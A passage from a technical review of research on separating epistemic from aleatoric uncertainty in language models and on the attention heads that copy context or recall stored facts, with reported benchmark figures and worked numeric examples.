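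The guarantee disappears once several answers may be right. If a model gives three answers a probability of one third each, its epistemic uncertainty is zero when the true distribution is also even, but $\ln 3$, about 1.10, when only one of the three is right. Tomov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every possible model distribution $p$. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution equals $p$, and at least $\ln K$ if the only right answer is the one to which $p$ gives the lowest probability, where $K$ is the number of answers. No score computed from the answer probabilities alone, including semantic entropy, can tell these cases apart. Most of the experiments in the previous section reduce the problem by asking questions with one right answer, but ordinary text is not restricted in this way.

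*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. It tested how well 16 uncertainty scores ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where random ranking gets 0 and perfect ranking gets 1. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4.1, all 16 scores did worse on the questions with several right answers than on those with one. Semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The score that relied on asking the model how confident it was fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.26.

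Uncertainty estimates rose when a question had several valid answers and fell when it was vague, so a low-entropy group can still include questions too vague for anyone to answer as asked.

### Labelling tokens with a larger model

Ahdritz and colleagues wanted to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in ordinary text, where nobody has recorded which words were predictable, so they used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If LLaMA 7B is uncertain about the next token and LLaMA 65B is nearly certain, a model with more knowledge could predict the token, so they label the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic. If the larger model is uncertain too, they call the uncertainty "aleatoric-like". In a passage about Robert Oppenheimer, for example, LLaMA 7B's top guesses for the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born, were Max, Arnold and Albert. LLaMA 30B's entropy at the same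 point was more than 2 bits lower.

Ahdritz and colleagues used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the larger model couldn't have memorised them. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a detector could do well just by reporting the smaller model's entropy. To prevent this, they kept only tokens where the smaller model's entropy fell in a narrow band, usually 2 to 3 bits. Within the band, a token counted as epistemic if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and as aleatoric-like if it was within 0.1 bits of the smaller model's. They discarded everything in between. They also balanced the two labels for each preceding token, because entropy tends to be high after some tokens, such as a full stop, whatever the text is about.

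The labels are wrong in some cases. One article breaks off partway through Anastas Ngjela's dates of birth and death. The date has only one correct continuation, but LLaMA 30B couldn't predict it, so the label is aleatoric-like. The opposite error occurs when a larger model has memorised a passage and predicts its wording with high confidence, even though the wording could easily have been different. The label then counts the smaller model's uncertainty about that wording as missing knowledge.

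### Reading the label from the smaller model

Ahdritz and colleagues then trained *linear probes* to predict these labels from the smaller model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. These probes have no access to the larger model after training.

The results are *AUC* scores. AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen epistemic token a higher score than a randomly chosen aleatoric-like token. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

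On Wikipedia text, the linear probe for LLaMA 7B reached 0.94 with labels from LLaMA 30B and 0.93 with labels from LLaMA 65B. The best threshold on the model's own entropy reached 0.54 in both cases. The probe for Pythia 1.4B, with labels from Pythia 12B, reached 0.87. Without further training, the LLaMA 7B probe with 30B labels scored 0.88 on Stack Exchange posts, 0.82 on code and 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings. The Pythia probe dropped to 0.67 on code.

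These figures come from an easier task than a user would face, because the test sets contained equal numbers of both labels and no borderline tokens. Putting the borderline tokens back lowered the AUC for LLaMA 7B and 65B from 0.93 to 0.83. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the larger model's entropy on text with its natural mix of tokens. When the network predicted that the larger model had less than 1 bit of entropy on a token, it was right 70% of the time, but it found only 14% of such tokens.

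It is less clear what the probes detect. Every token in the band leaves the smaller model about equally uncertain, so a probe only has to recognise positions with a single right continuation. A phrase like "in the city centre of" signals that a place name comes next, and a model could learn this without estimating what it doesn't know. Activations from the first layer of Pythia 1.4B already carried enough information for the task, which fits this explanation. The probes' transfer from Wikipedia to code and parliamentary debates is evidence that they don't rely on cues specific to one kind of text, but they could still rely on more general cues.

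Tomov and colleagues instead used linear probes to predict how far a model's answers were from the true distribution. On questions that can have several answers, the probes' AUC was only 0.56 to 0.65. The models and texts were different, but the contrast suggests that it is easier to tell from a model's activations whether a question has one answer than how much the model knows about it.

### The In-Context Learning Test

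Training a probe requires a larger model, which isn't available for the most capable models. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore proposed a second detector that uses only the model under study. It relies on the expectation described at the start: a model should copy a hint about which country Vänern is in, but have little reason to copy one way of continuing "Vänern is". They call it the *In-Context Learning Test*, and it works like this:

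1. Give the model a prompt and take its most probable next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, build a new text: the prompt, the candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the prompt again.
3. Run the model on each new text and compute the entropy of its next-token probabilities.
4. Record the lowest of these entropies. A low value counts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

The table works through both Vänern prompts with invented numbers. Ahdritz and colleagues made up those for the first prompt to explain the method, and those for the second are added here for contrast. Both prompts start from the same probabilities as before (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, an entropy of 1.52 bits).

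| Prompt | Hint | Probabilities after the hint | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vänern is the largest lake in | Sweden | Sweden 0.90, Norway 0.05, Europe 0.05 | 0.57 |
| | Norway | Sweden 0.05, Norway 0.90, Europe 0.05 | 0.57 |
| | Europe | Sweden 0.30, Norway 0.40, Europe 0.30 | 1.57 |
| Vänern is | a | a 0.50, the 0.30, located 0.20 | 1.49 |
| | the | a 0.30, the 0.50, located 0.20 | 1.49 |
| | located | a 0.35, the 0.35, located 0.30 | 1.58 |

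The lowest entropy is 0.57 bits for the first prompt and 1.49 for the second, so the test would classify the uncertainty in the first as epistemic. The test works even if the model hasn't learned the right answer, since the false hint, Norway, lowers the entropy as much as the true one.

The separator makes the hint look like part of a different document. Text from a different document would be useful evidence about a fact, but not about a free choice of words.

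### A model that learned when to copy

Before trying the test on real models, Ahdritz and colleagues checked that a transformer can learn to copy selectively. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions. Each question had one bit for its type, a string of bits identifying it, and a one-bit answer. For "epistemic" questions, they drew the answer at random once and kept it fixed. For "aleatoric" questions, they drew a new answer every time the question appeared. Some questions occurred twice in the same prompt, so the model had chances to copy.

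After training, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50% on both types of question. When the prompt included the question with an answer, the model gave that answer a higher probability if the question was epistemic, whether or not the answer was correct. If the question was aleatoric, the probabilities did not change.

Training rewarded this behaviour, since an earlier answer predicts the next one only for epistemic questions. But the first bit indicated the question type, so the model did not need to detect whether it knew the answer. The epistemic questions in the evaluation were also absent from training, so the result does not show whether the model would copy less once it had memorised an answer.

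### Results on LLaMA and Pythia

The test works on real text, but much less well than the probes. The table gives the AUC for tokens from Wikipedia, next to the AUC from the smaller model's entropy alone.

| Model tested | Labels from | Entropy band (bits) | In-Context Learning Test | Entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 2–3 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 3–4 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
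| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 2–3 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 3–4 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 2–3 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B | 2–3 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | 2–3 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 1B | Pythia 12B | 2–3 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

An AUC of 0.71 means that the test ranks 29 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. Some of these errors probably come from wrong labels. In one published failure, the unfinished dates of Anastas Ngjela were labelled aleatoric-like, but the test classified them differently, arguably with good reason. In other cases the test itself was wrong. One text broke off before the name of the state whose parliament was elected in the Anhalt state election of June 1924. LLaMA 30B predicted the next token with high confidence, but the test did not classify the token as epistemic.

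The lower figure for LLaMA 30B could mean that stronger models copy less selectively. It could also mean that the facts LLaMA 65B knows and LLaMA 30B doesn't are harder to recognise as facts. One pair of models isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

The test needs a separator between the two copies of the prompt. Ahdritz and colleagues varied it in a further set of runs with LLaMA 7B and 30B. The standard separator, which marks the beginning of a document, gave an AUC of 0.68. A marker for the end of a document gave 0.62, and no marker gave 0.56, no better than entropy alone. LLaMA's selectivity may therefore not extend to the knowledge conflicts in the previous section, where the false statement and the question usually appear in the same document.

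Pythia models of every size repeated their context almost regardless of the prompt. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that the separator is involved here too, because Pythia's training data marked only the ends of documents, but they did not establish the cause.

The choice of hint mattered less than one might expect. When Ahdritz and colleagues replaced the model's top candidates with random tokens, LLaMA 7B still scored 0.61. Most random tokens make no sense as continuations, so the test must partly measure how easily repeated text influences the model in general, rather than how the model weighs a plausible answer.

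### The problem of circularity

The In-Context Learning Test labels a prompt epistemic, meaning that the model lacks knowledge, because the model copied. If a researcher sorted prompts by this test and then reported that the model copies more on the epistemic ones, the finding would be circular. Pythia repeats nearly everything, so the test would label nearly all of its prompts epistemic, including those with many right answers.

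The evaluation by Ahdritz and colleagues avoids this problem because its labels come from the larger model's entropy, not from copying. The result is therefore independent evidence that LLaMA 7B copies more readily where a larger model's next-token entropy is low. But it doesn't establish that missing knowledge causes the copying. The comparison included only tokens LLaMA 7B was uncertain about, so it had no well-known facts. It contrasted positions that allow one continuation with positions that allow many, so the form of the sentence might be responsible, as with the two Vänern prompts.

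To study the cause of copying, a researcher needs a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on how the model responds to context. The larger model's labels meet this requirement. Agreement between closed-book answers also meets it if the questions have one right answer, and so does a probe if its training labels don't depend on how the model responds to context.

### Later methods based on hints

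Several later methods also estimate epistemic uncertainty from how a model responds to added text. Yadkori and colleagues proposed one of them, *iterative prompting*, in 2024. It puts a model's own answer into the prompt, repeats the question, and computes the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much the second depends on the first. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers. The mutual information is zero if its second answer doesn't depend on the one in the prompt, and 1 bit if it always repeats the one in the prompt. The method treats the second case as missing knowledge. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the procedure to computer programs.

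Tomov and colleagues tested iterative prompting on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each with and without instruction tuning. The AUC here is the probability that, of two questions, the one with more epistemic uncertainty gets the higher score. Iterative prompting had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 on trivia questions with one right answer. On two sets of questions that can have several answers, its AUC was 0.53 to 0.66, although the method was designed for such questions. Semantic entropy, which uses no hints, did about as well, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.91 on the trivia questions and 0.52 to 0.67 on the others.

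They argue that iterative prompting assumes a model that knows the answers will not be swayed by a misleading answer in the prompt. Research on knowledge conflicts contradicts this assumption. Xie and colleagues, for example, found that models accept most coherent false passages. A model that follows the prompt despite knowing the answers will appear not to know them.

The benchmark may account for part of the poor result. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution from how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, their estimate is 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that answers "fuel" 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two gets an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.86, even though all its answers are right. However, *Why Don't You Know?* marked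 answers only as right or wrong and also found that uncertainty scores got worse when several answers were valid. The benchmark is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though none of the 16 scores tested in that paper used hints.

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, take the average effect of a hint instead of the largest. They add an extra question to the prompt, let the model imagine an answer $u$ to it, and see how much this reduces the entropy of the answer $y$ to the original question:

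$$\text{epistemic estimate} = H(y) - \sum_u p(u)\,H(y \mid u)$$

If the extra question just repeats the original one, the invented numbers in the Vänern table give 0.75 bits for the largest-lake prompt and 0.02 bits for "Vänern is".

The method assumes that the model updates like a Bayesian reasoner. If it does, its predictions after each imagined answer, weighted by how likely that answer was, must average to its original prediction. The invented Vänern numbers fail this check, since they average to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10 instead of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In a synthetic classification task with Qwen2.5-14B, Jayasekera and colleagues found that repeating the original question, as the In-Context Learning Test does, failed the check by more than using a slightly altered question. They therefore prefer altered questions and discard those that fail by too much.

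They note that passing the check doesn't guarantee Bayesian behaviour, and indiscriminate copying is an example. A model that gave every hint a probability of 0.9 and split the rest evenly would average 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. It would nearly pass the check, whether the question had one right answer or many.

The results on real questions were mixed. Jayasekera and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B 15 example questions from one yes/no question set and tried to detect which test questions came from a different set. Across six pairings of sets, the AUC of the epistemic estimate ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. It beat total entropy in four pairings but fell below chance in the other two. The task is also only loosely related to copying, because the estimate measures the uncertainty that remains after the examples in the prompt, not gaps in what the model learned in training.

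These later methods therefore don't clearly improve on the In-Context Learning Test, although the tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly. The evidence comes from models of 8 to 14 billion parameters released in 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 might respond to hints more selectively.

### When copying does measure ignorance

There is a setting in which the link between copying and ignorance is a theorem and not an assumption. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, such as the replies of two randomly chosen experts. The model predicts the second answer after seeing the first, like a student looking at a neighbour's paper. If it already knows how experts answer, looking gives it no advantage. The amount by which it "cheats" on an answer $y$ is

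$$V(y) = p(y)\,\bigl[\,p(y \mid y) - p(y)\,\bigr]$$

where $p(y \mid y)$ is the probability of $y$ when the first answer was also $y$.

A model predicts a 50% chance of heads for each of two coins. It has learned that the first is fair, so seeing that coin land heads doesn't change its prediction for the next flip, and $V$ is zero. The second lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, but the model hasn't learned which. After one head, the predicted chance of another rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so $V = 0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.5) = 0.16$. Whether the second coin's true chance of heads is 90% or 10%, the original prediction is off by 0.4, so its squared error is also 0.16. Johnson and colleagues prove that $V$ equals the expected squared error of the model's probability for $y$ whenever its predictions for pairs are calibrated.

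The proof needs both the calibration and the independent pairs, and ordinary language-model training isn't designed to provide either. Two mentions of a fact in one document usually have the same author, and a phrase may recur because the writer likes it or is quoting. A model trained on such text can learn to copy for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. The document separator in the In-Context Learning Test can be seen as an attempt to restore independence, which may be why the test fails without it.

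Johnson and colleagues tested their method on image classification, an artificial language and a navigation task, but not on a general-purpose language model. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantees to more than two answers per item, with experiments on images. Applying either method to a language model would require several independent answers to each of many questions.

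## Finding the parts of the model that copy and recall

Passive competition and active control can produce the same answers through different activity inside the model. To tell them apart, researchers have looked for the attention heads that copy and recall, and measured what each head adds to the logits of the two answers. Most of this work has been on small models. The most detailed results are for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. The largest models studied head by head have about 8 billion parameters.

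### Three ways to examine an attention head

*Logit attribution* measures how much a head adds directly to each answer's logit. The model's last matrix holds a vector $u_t$ for every token $t$, and multiplying the final residual stream by $u_t$ gives the token's logit. Since the stream is a sum, the same multiplication works on the output $h$ of a single head. The difference

$$\Delta = h \cdot u_{\text{context}} - h \cdot u_{\text{stored}}$$

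is positive if the head favours the context's answer and negative if it favours the stored one. A head that added 0.9 to the logit of "London" and 0.2 to that of "Warsaw" would have a $\Delta$ of 0.7. Applying the last matrix to the whole residual stream after an intermediate layer, a method called the *logit lens*, gives a running score for each answer, though it can mislead in early layers.

Logit attribution misses indirect effects. A head that changes where a later head attends may add nothing to either logit itself.

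In *scaling*, researchers multiply a head's activity by a number $\alpha$ and record how the answers change. An $\alpha$ of 5 amplifies the head, 0 removes it, and a negative value reverses what it adds. They scale either the head's entire output or a single attention weight, such as the weight from the last token to the false answer.

*Ablation* removes a head's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many texts. Scaling and ablation both capture indirect effects, but other heads may partly compensate for the change.

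### One false statement, layer by layer

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-2 small processes the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They averaged their results across 10,000 prompts of the same form. In their notation, L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

1. In the early layers, the two answers are strongest in different places. The logit lens finds "Google" mainly at the token "Google" and "Apple" mainly at "iPhone". At the second mention of the subject, the first feed-forward layer raises the true answer's average logit from 0.9 to 1.93.
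2. Layers 0 to 4 do almost nothing to favour either answer at the last token, where the model makes its prediction.
3. In the later layers, attention heads carry "Google" to the last token. L7H2 and L7H10 supply 75% of layer 7's push towards the false answer, and L9H6 and L9H9 supply 65% of layer 9's. L10H0 and L10H10 add to it.
4. L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to "Google", but they lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05.
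5. After the last layer, the logits of both answers are around 15. The false answer is ahead in 96% of prompts.

Attention contributes more to the false answer's lead than the feed-forward layers do. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the analysis in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) and found that attention added about 1.3 to the lead in layers 7 and 9, while no feed-forward layer added more than about 0.7.

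L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer, "Apple", by lowering "Google", whereas Ortu and colleagues had expected such heads to promote "Apple". Together the two heads accounted for almost 70% of attention heads' total negative contribution to the false answer. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, and multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised it from 4% to 50%. Applying the same multiplication to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. The copying term $c$ is therefore what some heads add to the context's answer minus what others take away.

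The models also gave the true answer more often when the false one was similar in meaning. In Pythia-6.9B, the share of true answers reached almost 45% for the most similar pairs. This may be because similar words have similar output vectors, so a head that copies "Google" also raises the score of "Apple" a little.

Two flaws in the prompts limit what we can conclude about recall from these results. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts the model could complete correctly without the false statement. But Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the true answer as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, though Pythia-6.9B did for 9,137. Many subjects also contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can complete that prompt by copying "Microsoft" from the subject, without having stored who made the product.

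Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that the subject contained the true answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. To suppress the false answer, they multiplied the two heads' attention to it by ten. GPT-2 then gave the true answer for 71% of the prompts that contained it in the subject. For the other prompts, it gave the true answer 23% of the time and neither answer 45% of the time. So suppressing the false answer often left GPT-2 with no recalled fact to give instead. Pythia-6.9B could recall more of the facts, and its share of true answers on prompts without the answer in the subject rose from about 30% to about 40%.

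### A constant copying signal, with numbers

The table below uses invented numbers to show how much passive competition can explain without any change in the copying heads. The copying term stays at 3 logits, as before, while recall's lead $r$ varies, so the probability of copying is the logistic function of $3 - r$. The table also shows two interventions, one that adds one logit to copying and one that removes recall.

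| Lead from recall ($r$) | No intervention | Copying raised from 3 to 4 | Recall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (well-known fact) | 5% | 12% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 0 (unknown fact) | 95% | 98% | 95% |

In the second column, the probability of copying rises from 5% to 95% as knowledge weakens, although the copying signal stays the same. Strengthening the copying signal raises all three probabilities, but they still rise steeply as knowledge weakens. Removing recall makes the probabilities equal, because the facts differed only in recall.

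If the model actively controlled how much it copies, the probability of copying would still depend on how well known the fact is after recall was removed. For example, if copying added 1 logit for the well-known fact and 5 for the unknown one, the probabilities without recall would be 73% and 99%.

### Memory heads and in-context heads

Yu and colleagues ran experiments much like the two interventions in the table. In each prompt, they stated the wrong capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. They paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make almost 63,000 prompts, and counted how often each name appeared in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models.

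Pythia-1.4B gave the real capital more often for countries that appeared more often in the Pile. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled more capitals, starting with those of the most frequently mentioned countries.

Models also copied an inserted capital more readily when it was rarely mentioned, like Palikir, than when it was often mentioned, like Beijing. A copying term that is the same for every inserted answer can't easily explain this. Perhaps the model has learned that Beijing is the capital of China, which makes it a less likely answer for Poland, but has learned little about Palikir. Whatever the reason, a fair comparison of well-known and obscure countries needs inserted cities that are mentioned about equally often.

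Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts on which Pythia-1.4B copied and 100 on which it recalled, and computed $\Delta$ for all 384 heads. They then scaled the most promising ones. This gave them one *memory head*, in layer 15 of 24, which favours the stored answer, and one *in-context head*, in layer 19, which favours the context's answer.

Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of context answers from 26% to 86% and cut the share of real capitals from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of real capitals only to 50%. Amplifying the in-context head added about 12 percentage points to the share of context answers. Copying was therefore easier to induce than recall, and Farahani and colleagues later found the same asymmetry with a different method.

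Reversing the memory head removed the effect of frequency, so the model copied about equally often for rare and common countries. The effect remained when the in-context head was amplified. Both results match the table, which makes them some of the more direct evidence for passive competition.

They are still far from decisive. Values of 86% and 4% left little room for a slope to show. A negative multiplier also doesn't just remove recall but subtracts from the stored answer, most where the memory signal was strongest, which could hide a slope in the copying signal. Because the in-context head comes four layers after the memory head, changing the memory head might also have changed any uncertainty signal that the later head receives. A better test would set the memory head's contribution to the same value for every country and measure what the in-context head adds.

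The memory head was also specialized, with weights that mostly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to facts from other fields, the model gave both stored answers and answers from the context less often. The head reduces copying in questions about capitals by supplying geographical information, and there is no sign that it promotes true answers in general.

None of these heads is a dedicated switch between the two sources. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built a switch into models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Their models compute ordinary next-token probabilities $p_{\text{LM}}$ and a second set $p_{\text{copy}}$ that covers only tokens already in the context, and then mix them:

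$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}$$

The model sets a new value of $\lambda$ for each token. Models of this kind rely on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the new component performs part of their function. A researcher could test such a model for active control by checking whether $\lambda$ is higher for obscure facts. In an ordinary transformer, any equivalent of $\lambda$ would be spread over heads and neurons that also have other functions.

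### Heads that suppress copying

L10H7, one of the two heads that lowered "Google", is among the best-understood components of any language model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what it does on ordinary web text. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
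3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

They confirmed the second and third steps from the head's weights. In a simplified setting, for 96% of the tokens in the vocabulary, strongly predicting a token made the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. When they then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

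This means L10H7 does something much simpler than checking facts. It responds to a predicted repetition, and on web text this usually improves the model's predictions. But McDougall and colleagues don't explain what determines how strongly the head acts in a given context, so active control remains possible. If the head suppressed copying more for well-known facts, the net copying term would be smaller for those facts. The experiments by Ortu and colleagues don't show whether this happens, because they didn't compare well-known facts with obscure ones.

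Copy suppression can also make a copying head look less important than it is when the head is ablated. McDougall and colleagues used unfinished sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives something to someone not yet named. The right next word is "John", and GPT-2 small relies on three heads to copy it to the end of the prompt. After those three heads were ablated, the suppressing heads had less to suppress. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the resulting compensation for the lost heads.

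Suppression appears later in training than copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested similar sentences on Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Early in training, the models came to prefer the name that appeared twice, the wrong one. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160M model chose the right name only 32% of the time, although its general predictions were improving. A group of heads was already copying the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it gave the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention. Transplanting that head's final weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement, depending on model size. A model can copy strongly for a time because it has not yet developed the heads that restrain copying.

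### Suppressing true statements

Ortu and colleagues had linked L10H7 and L11H10 to factual recall, which raised the possibility that these heads suppress false answers in particular. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing every false answer in the prompts with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". The heads should still suppress "Apple" if they suppress all copying, but not if they target only false answers.

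Strengthening the heads that favour facts in a conflict also made the models less likely to repeat true statements from the context. When the heads' attention to the answer was multiplied by five, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time, and with a multiplier of ten, less than 70%. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a multiplier of ten, and mostly produced words such as "the" or "also" instead. These heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, which is strong evidence against treating them as detectors of false or unreliable text, at least in these two models. Some other signal could still adjust copying through them.

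Repeated wording also accounts for much of the copying in these experiments. Campregher and colleagues changed the false statement to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." but kept the original wording of the sentence GPT-2 had to complete. GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 4% to 22%. When both sentences had the new form, so that the wording matched again, the share was below 1%.

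Dotsinski and colleagues found a larger effect when they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". Among prompts on which GPT-2 small gave one of the two answers, it gave the true one 50% of the time, compared with 5% for the original form. Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as amplifying the two suppressing heads. So for most of these facts, recall was competing with an unusually strong copying signal.

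### Heads that change sides

Several results suggest that not every head consistently favours either the context's answer or the stored one. Campregher and colleagues grouped the prompts by type of answer and found that a head's contribution depended on whether the answer was a place, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2, the main heads' contributions varied in strength, but each head favoured the same source across the groups. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads switched sources. L24H5, for example, favoured the context's answer for places and the stored answer for languages. Its average $\Delta$ over all prompts was only 0.03, so a search for heads with large averages would miss it.

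Specialised heads were also harder to find in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues found just one head that contributed a lot to copying. Switching it off, or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the stored answer, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%. Either copying in this model is spread over many heads or logit attribution fails to identify the important ones. The model has about as many parameters as Pythia-6.9B, so size alone can't explain the difference.

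Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that the form of the false statement matters too. They ablated heads in Gemma-2b as it answered questions about capitals, with the false capital given in the context as either one sentence or a coherent paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads had opposite effects in the two cases. Ablating head 3 in layer 9, for instance, raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 when the false claim was one sentence and lowered it by 0.17 when it was a paragraph.

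The effects of individual heads were not additive either. With the paragraph in the prompt, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the best head raised it to 0.12, and on the best three to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong suggest that changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then act differently. The logits are still a sum of every component's output, but those outputs depend on each other.

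The GPT-2 attention head L10H0 can help with both copying and recall. It is among the heads that copied "Google" in the experiments of Ortu and colleagues. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that the same head moves the name of the country to the last token when GPT-2 small recalls a capital. The head can't turn a country into its capital by itself. It moves a word to the position where the model uses it, and whether this helps with copying or recall depends on which word the head attends to.

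*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* supports a cleaner division between heads that copy and heads that recall. It used probes trained to detect particular entities in a model's activations, and found that contextual and stored knowledge move between tokens through distinct sets of heads. This may be compatible with the other results, because probes track where information goes, while ablation measures its effect on the answer. Heads could also have clearly separate roles within one kind of prompt but change roles between kinds. For a test of active control, it is safest to identify the copying heads using the same kind of prompt and the same type of answer as the test.

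### Separate routes for tokens and concepts

Models copy in more than one way. Feucht and colleagues searched four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that copy by meaning. They placed a word such as "waxwing" in a repeated text and looked for heads that raised the probability of the word's second token before the model had produced the first, since such a head must carry information about more than the next token. These *concept induction heads* attend to the end of a word, while *token induction heads* attend to the next token to be copied.

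In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left its copying of English words intact. Ablating the concept heads harmed its ability to translate and produce synonyms, but not its exact copying. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

Either token induction heads or concept heads could copy a false answer such as "David Nutter" from the context. An experimenter who measured only the token induction heads might find the same output for obscure and famous films and conclude that copying was constant, even though the concept heads' output varied.

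Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, also describe copying that doesn't depend on matching text. They removed the earlier cue that an induction head would match but kept the word available for copying. Copying became weaker but did not stop. Some heads copied both with and without the cue.

### Where copying happens

Despite these differences between heads, the copied and recalled answers seem to separate at a similar depth in many models. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to their 31 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

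He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, identified more precisely where Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, can copy names. They used questions such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" and let the last token attend to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the network. It succeeded most often with windows around layer 20 and near the end, and less often around layer 24. Blocking attention to the name around layer 20 or near the end also caused the most failures. No stored answer competed with the name, so the experiment does not show how the model resolves a conflict.

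The earlier layers still affected the outcome. When He and colleagues stopped the words around the name from attending to it, but let the last token attend to everything, the model gave another version of the name almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five question formats, it often gave a wrong name or none at all, because the last token attended much less to the right name. Restoring that attention corrected nearly all of these errors.

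The way a model processes the surrounding text can set how strongly its later layers copy. Active control requires a signal that forms before copying happens and changes how strong the copying is. Qwen3-8B has a route through which such a signal could act, but nobody has shown that uncertainty about a fact affects copying through this route.

### False statements also weaken recall

The numerical model above assumes that a false statement adds to one logit and leaves the other unchanged. But in an example from Kukreja and colleagues, placing "The capital of Germany is Munich." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 2.6. Even "Computers are useful.", which contains no rival answer, lowered it by 1.1.

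Researchers tested how an irrelevant sentence in the context affects recall in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The information about the subject was still present in the models, but certain attention heads moved part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then supported the right answer less, mainly because they contributed less information from the question. Whether a false answer in the context weakens recall in the same way has not been tested.

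If the false statement in the illustration also reduced recall's lead by 2.6, while copying still added 3, the probability of copying for the well-known fact would rise from 5% to 40%. An experimenter who measured recall only in prompts without the false statement would attribute the reduction to copying and estimate the copying term at 5.6 instead of 3. If obscure facts lost more of their recall signal than famous ones, this error would look like active control even if the copying heads behaved identically for both. A fair test has to measure recall while the false statement is in the prompt.

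## Testing whether an internal signal controls copying

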